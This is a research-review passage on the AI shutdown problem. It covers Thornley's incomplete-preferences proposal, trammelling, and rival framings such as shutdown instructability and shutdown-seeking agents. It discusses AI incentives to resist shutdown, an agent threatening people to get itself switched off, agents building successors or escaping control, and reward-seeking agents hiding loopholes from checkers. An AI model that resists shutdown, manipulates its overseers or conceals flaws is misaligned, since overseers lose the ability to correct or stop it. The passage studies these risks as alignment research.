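John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences make choices that are plainly worse than others available to them. For example, the person with no preference between careers might trade the law job with the extra $100 for the music job, then trade the music job for the law job without the $100. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems to show that such agents can avoid such choices.

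She could avoid it by remembering the first offer and refusing the second swap, but she would then be behaving as though she preferred music to the ordinary law job. Petersen calls this process trammelling. If it went far enough, an agent's preferences might become complete in practice, and the original problem would return.

Wentworth developed his view after discussions with Petersen. His *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) describes the button as a switch between any two goals, with shutdown as one example, as does Arbital's *Utility indifference*. Wentworth argues that the desired behaviour already implies incomplete preferences, at least as far as an observer can tell from the agent's choices. In the comments on his post, someone who appears to be Thornley calls this point "exactly right" and is optimistic about overcoming the next difficulty Wentworth raises. Another commenter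 points out that the discussion assumes the AI has a concept of a shutdown button, which raises the difficulty about matching concepts that ARC found in ELK.

The most sceptical reaction is a comment on *The Shutdown Problem*. Timestep Dominance requires an agent to care about what would happen if it were shut down at a particular time, even if shutdown at that time is very unlikely. The commenter argues that if developers could make an AI care about such remote possibilities, they could solve AI safety more simply by training it to do whatever people would have wanted in an unlikely world where humanity had agreed not to build AI before fully solving alignment. The commenter doesn't think developers can instil either kind of concern, and also doubts that the proposal would stop an agent from building successors.

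Experiments can answer part of this question. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) tests the training method on simple agents. Success with such agents is encouraging for the method, but it is weaker evidence about trammelling or successors, which become serious problems only for agents that plan far ahead.

Thornley has continued to revise his proposal. He changed its name from the Incomplete Preferences Proposal to the POST-Agents Proposal, after the rule "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", and has marked his earlier explanation as superseded. He expects the answer to include conditions on agents' preferences, and has urged philosophers and decision theorists to help find them.

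Other researchers question the target. In a comment on Akash's (2023) posted results, Ryan Carey argues that corrigibility is "not quite what we need for a safety guarantee" and proposes "shutdown instructability" instead. This includes obeying an instruction to shut down but replaces the traditional ban on manipulating people with other requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends agents that want to be shut down, which condition 3 rules out. If such an agent escapes human control, it should switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might threaten people to get them to press the button, but Goldstein considers that risk less serious.

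Thornley's proposal addresses only part of the original purpose. It is meant to remove the incentive to resist shutdown without force or penalties, as Soares and colleagues wanted. But they also hoped for an agent that would understand it might be flawed and help people correct it, and an agent that is only neutral about when it stops doesn't do that. Soares, who judged the entry, called it "a great start" but asked for a deeper account of what follows from abandoning the standard assumptions about preferences.

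### Signs of convergence

| When | Revision | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Soares and colleagues reject a fixed value for shutting down | rejected solution |
| 2015 | They reject utility indifference | rejected solution |
| 2022 | The contest lets entrants redefine the problem | patch to the wording |
| 2023 | Thornley asks for competence instead of maximisation | patch to the wording |
| 2023 | Snyder proves that two attractive conditions conflict | clearer purpose |
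| 2023 | Carey proposes shutdown instructability | patch to the wording |
| 2023 | Wentworth describes the button as a switch between any two goals | clearer purpose |
| 2024 | Goldstein allows agents to seek shutdown | patch to the wording |

These revisions don't converge on one statement. Thornley relaxed the condition about maximising, Carey replaced the ban on manipulation, and Goldstein dropped the ban on seeking shutdown. A solution to one version could fail another, and nobody has the authority to choose between them. For ELK, by contrast, ARC kept the same goal and judged every proposal against it, but defeated all of them.

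Researchers made more progress on what a solution must look like. Wentworth and Thornley disagree about much else, but both concluded that an agent with the desired behaviour will appear to have incomplete preferences. Friedl and colleagues proved that rewarding answers can't guarantee honesty unless the training method can also distinguish between equally capable systems. Results like these exclude many unintended solutions at once, so the person posing the problem may learn more from one of them than from a long list of patches.

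Two cases can't establish how often patching works. Both problems attracted attention because they were hard, and people had less reason to publicly record problems solved after one or two corrections. Nobody gave a second group of researchers the same problem without the revisions, so there is also no way to measure how much the revisions helped.

The solvers were also unusual in that most could read long explanations of why the problem mattered, and neither contest gave them much reason to hide a flaw. ARC invited entrants to supply counterexamples to their own ideas, and an early version of the AI Alignment Awards rules gave a quarter of the marks for explaining a proposal's limitations. An AI agent that earns its reward only when a checker accepts its answer has no such reason to point out a loophole.
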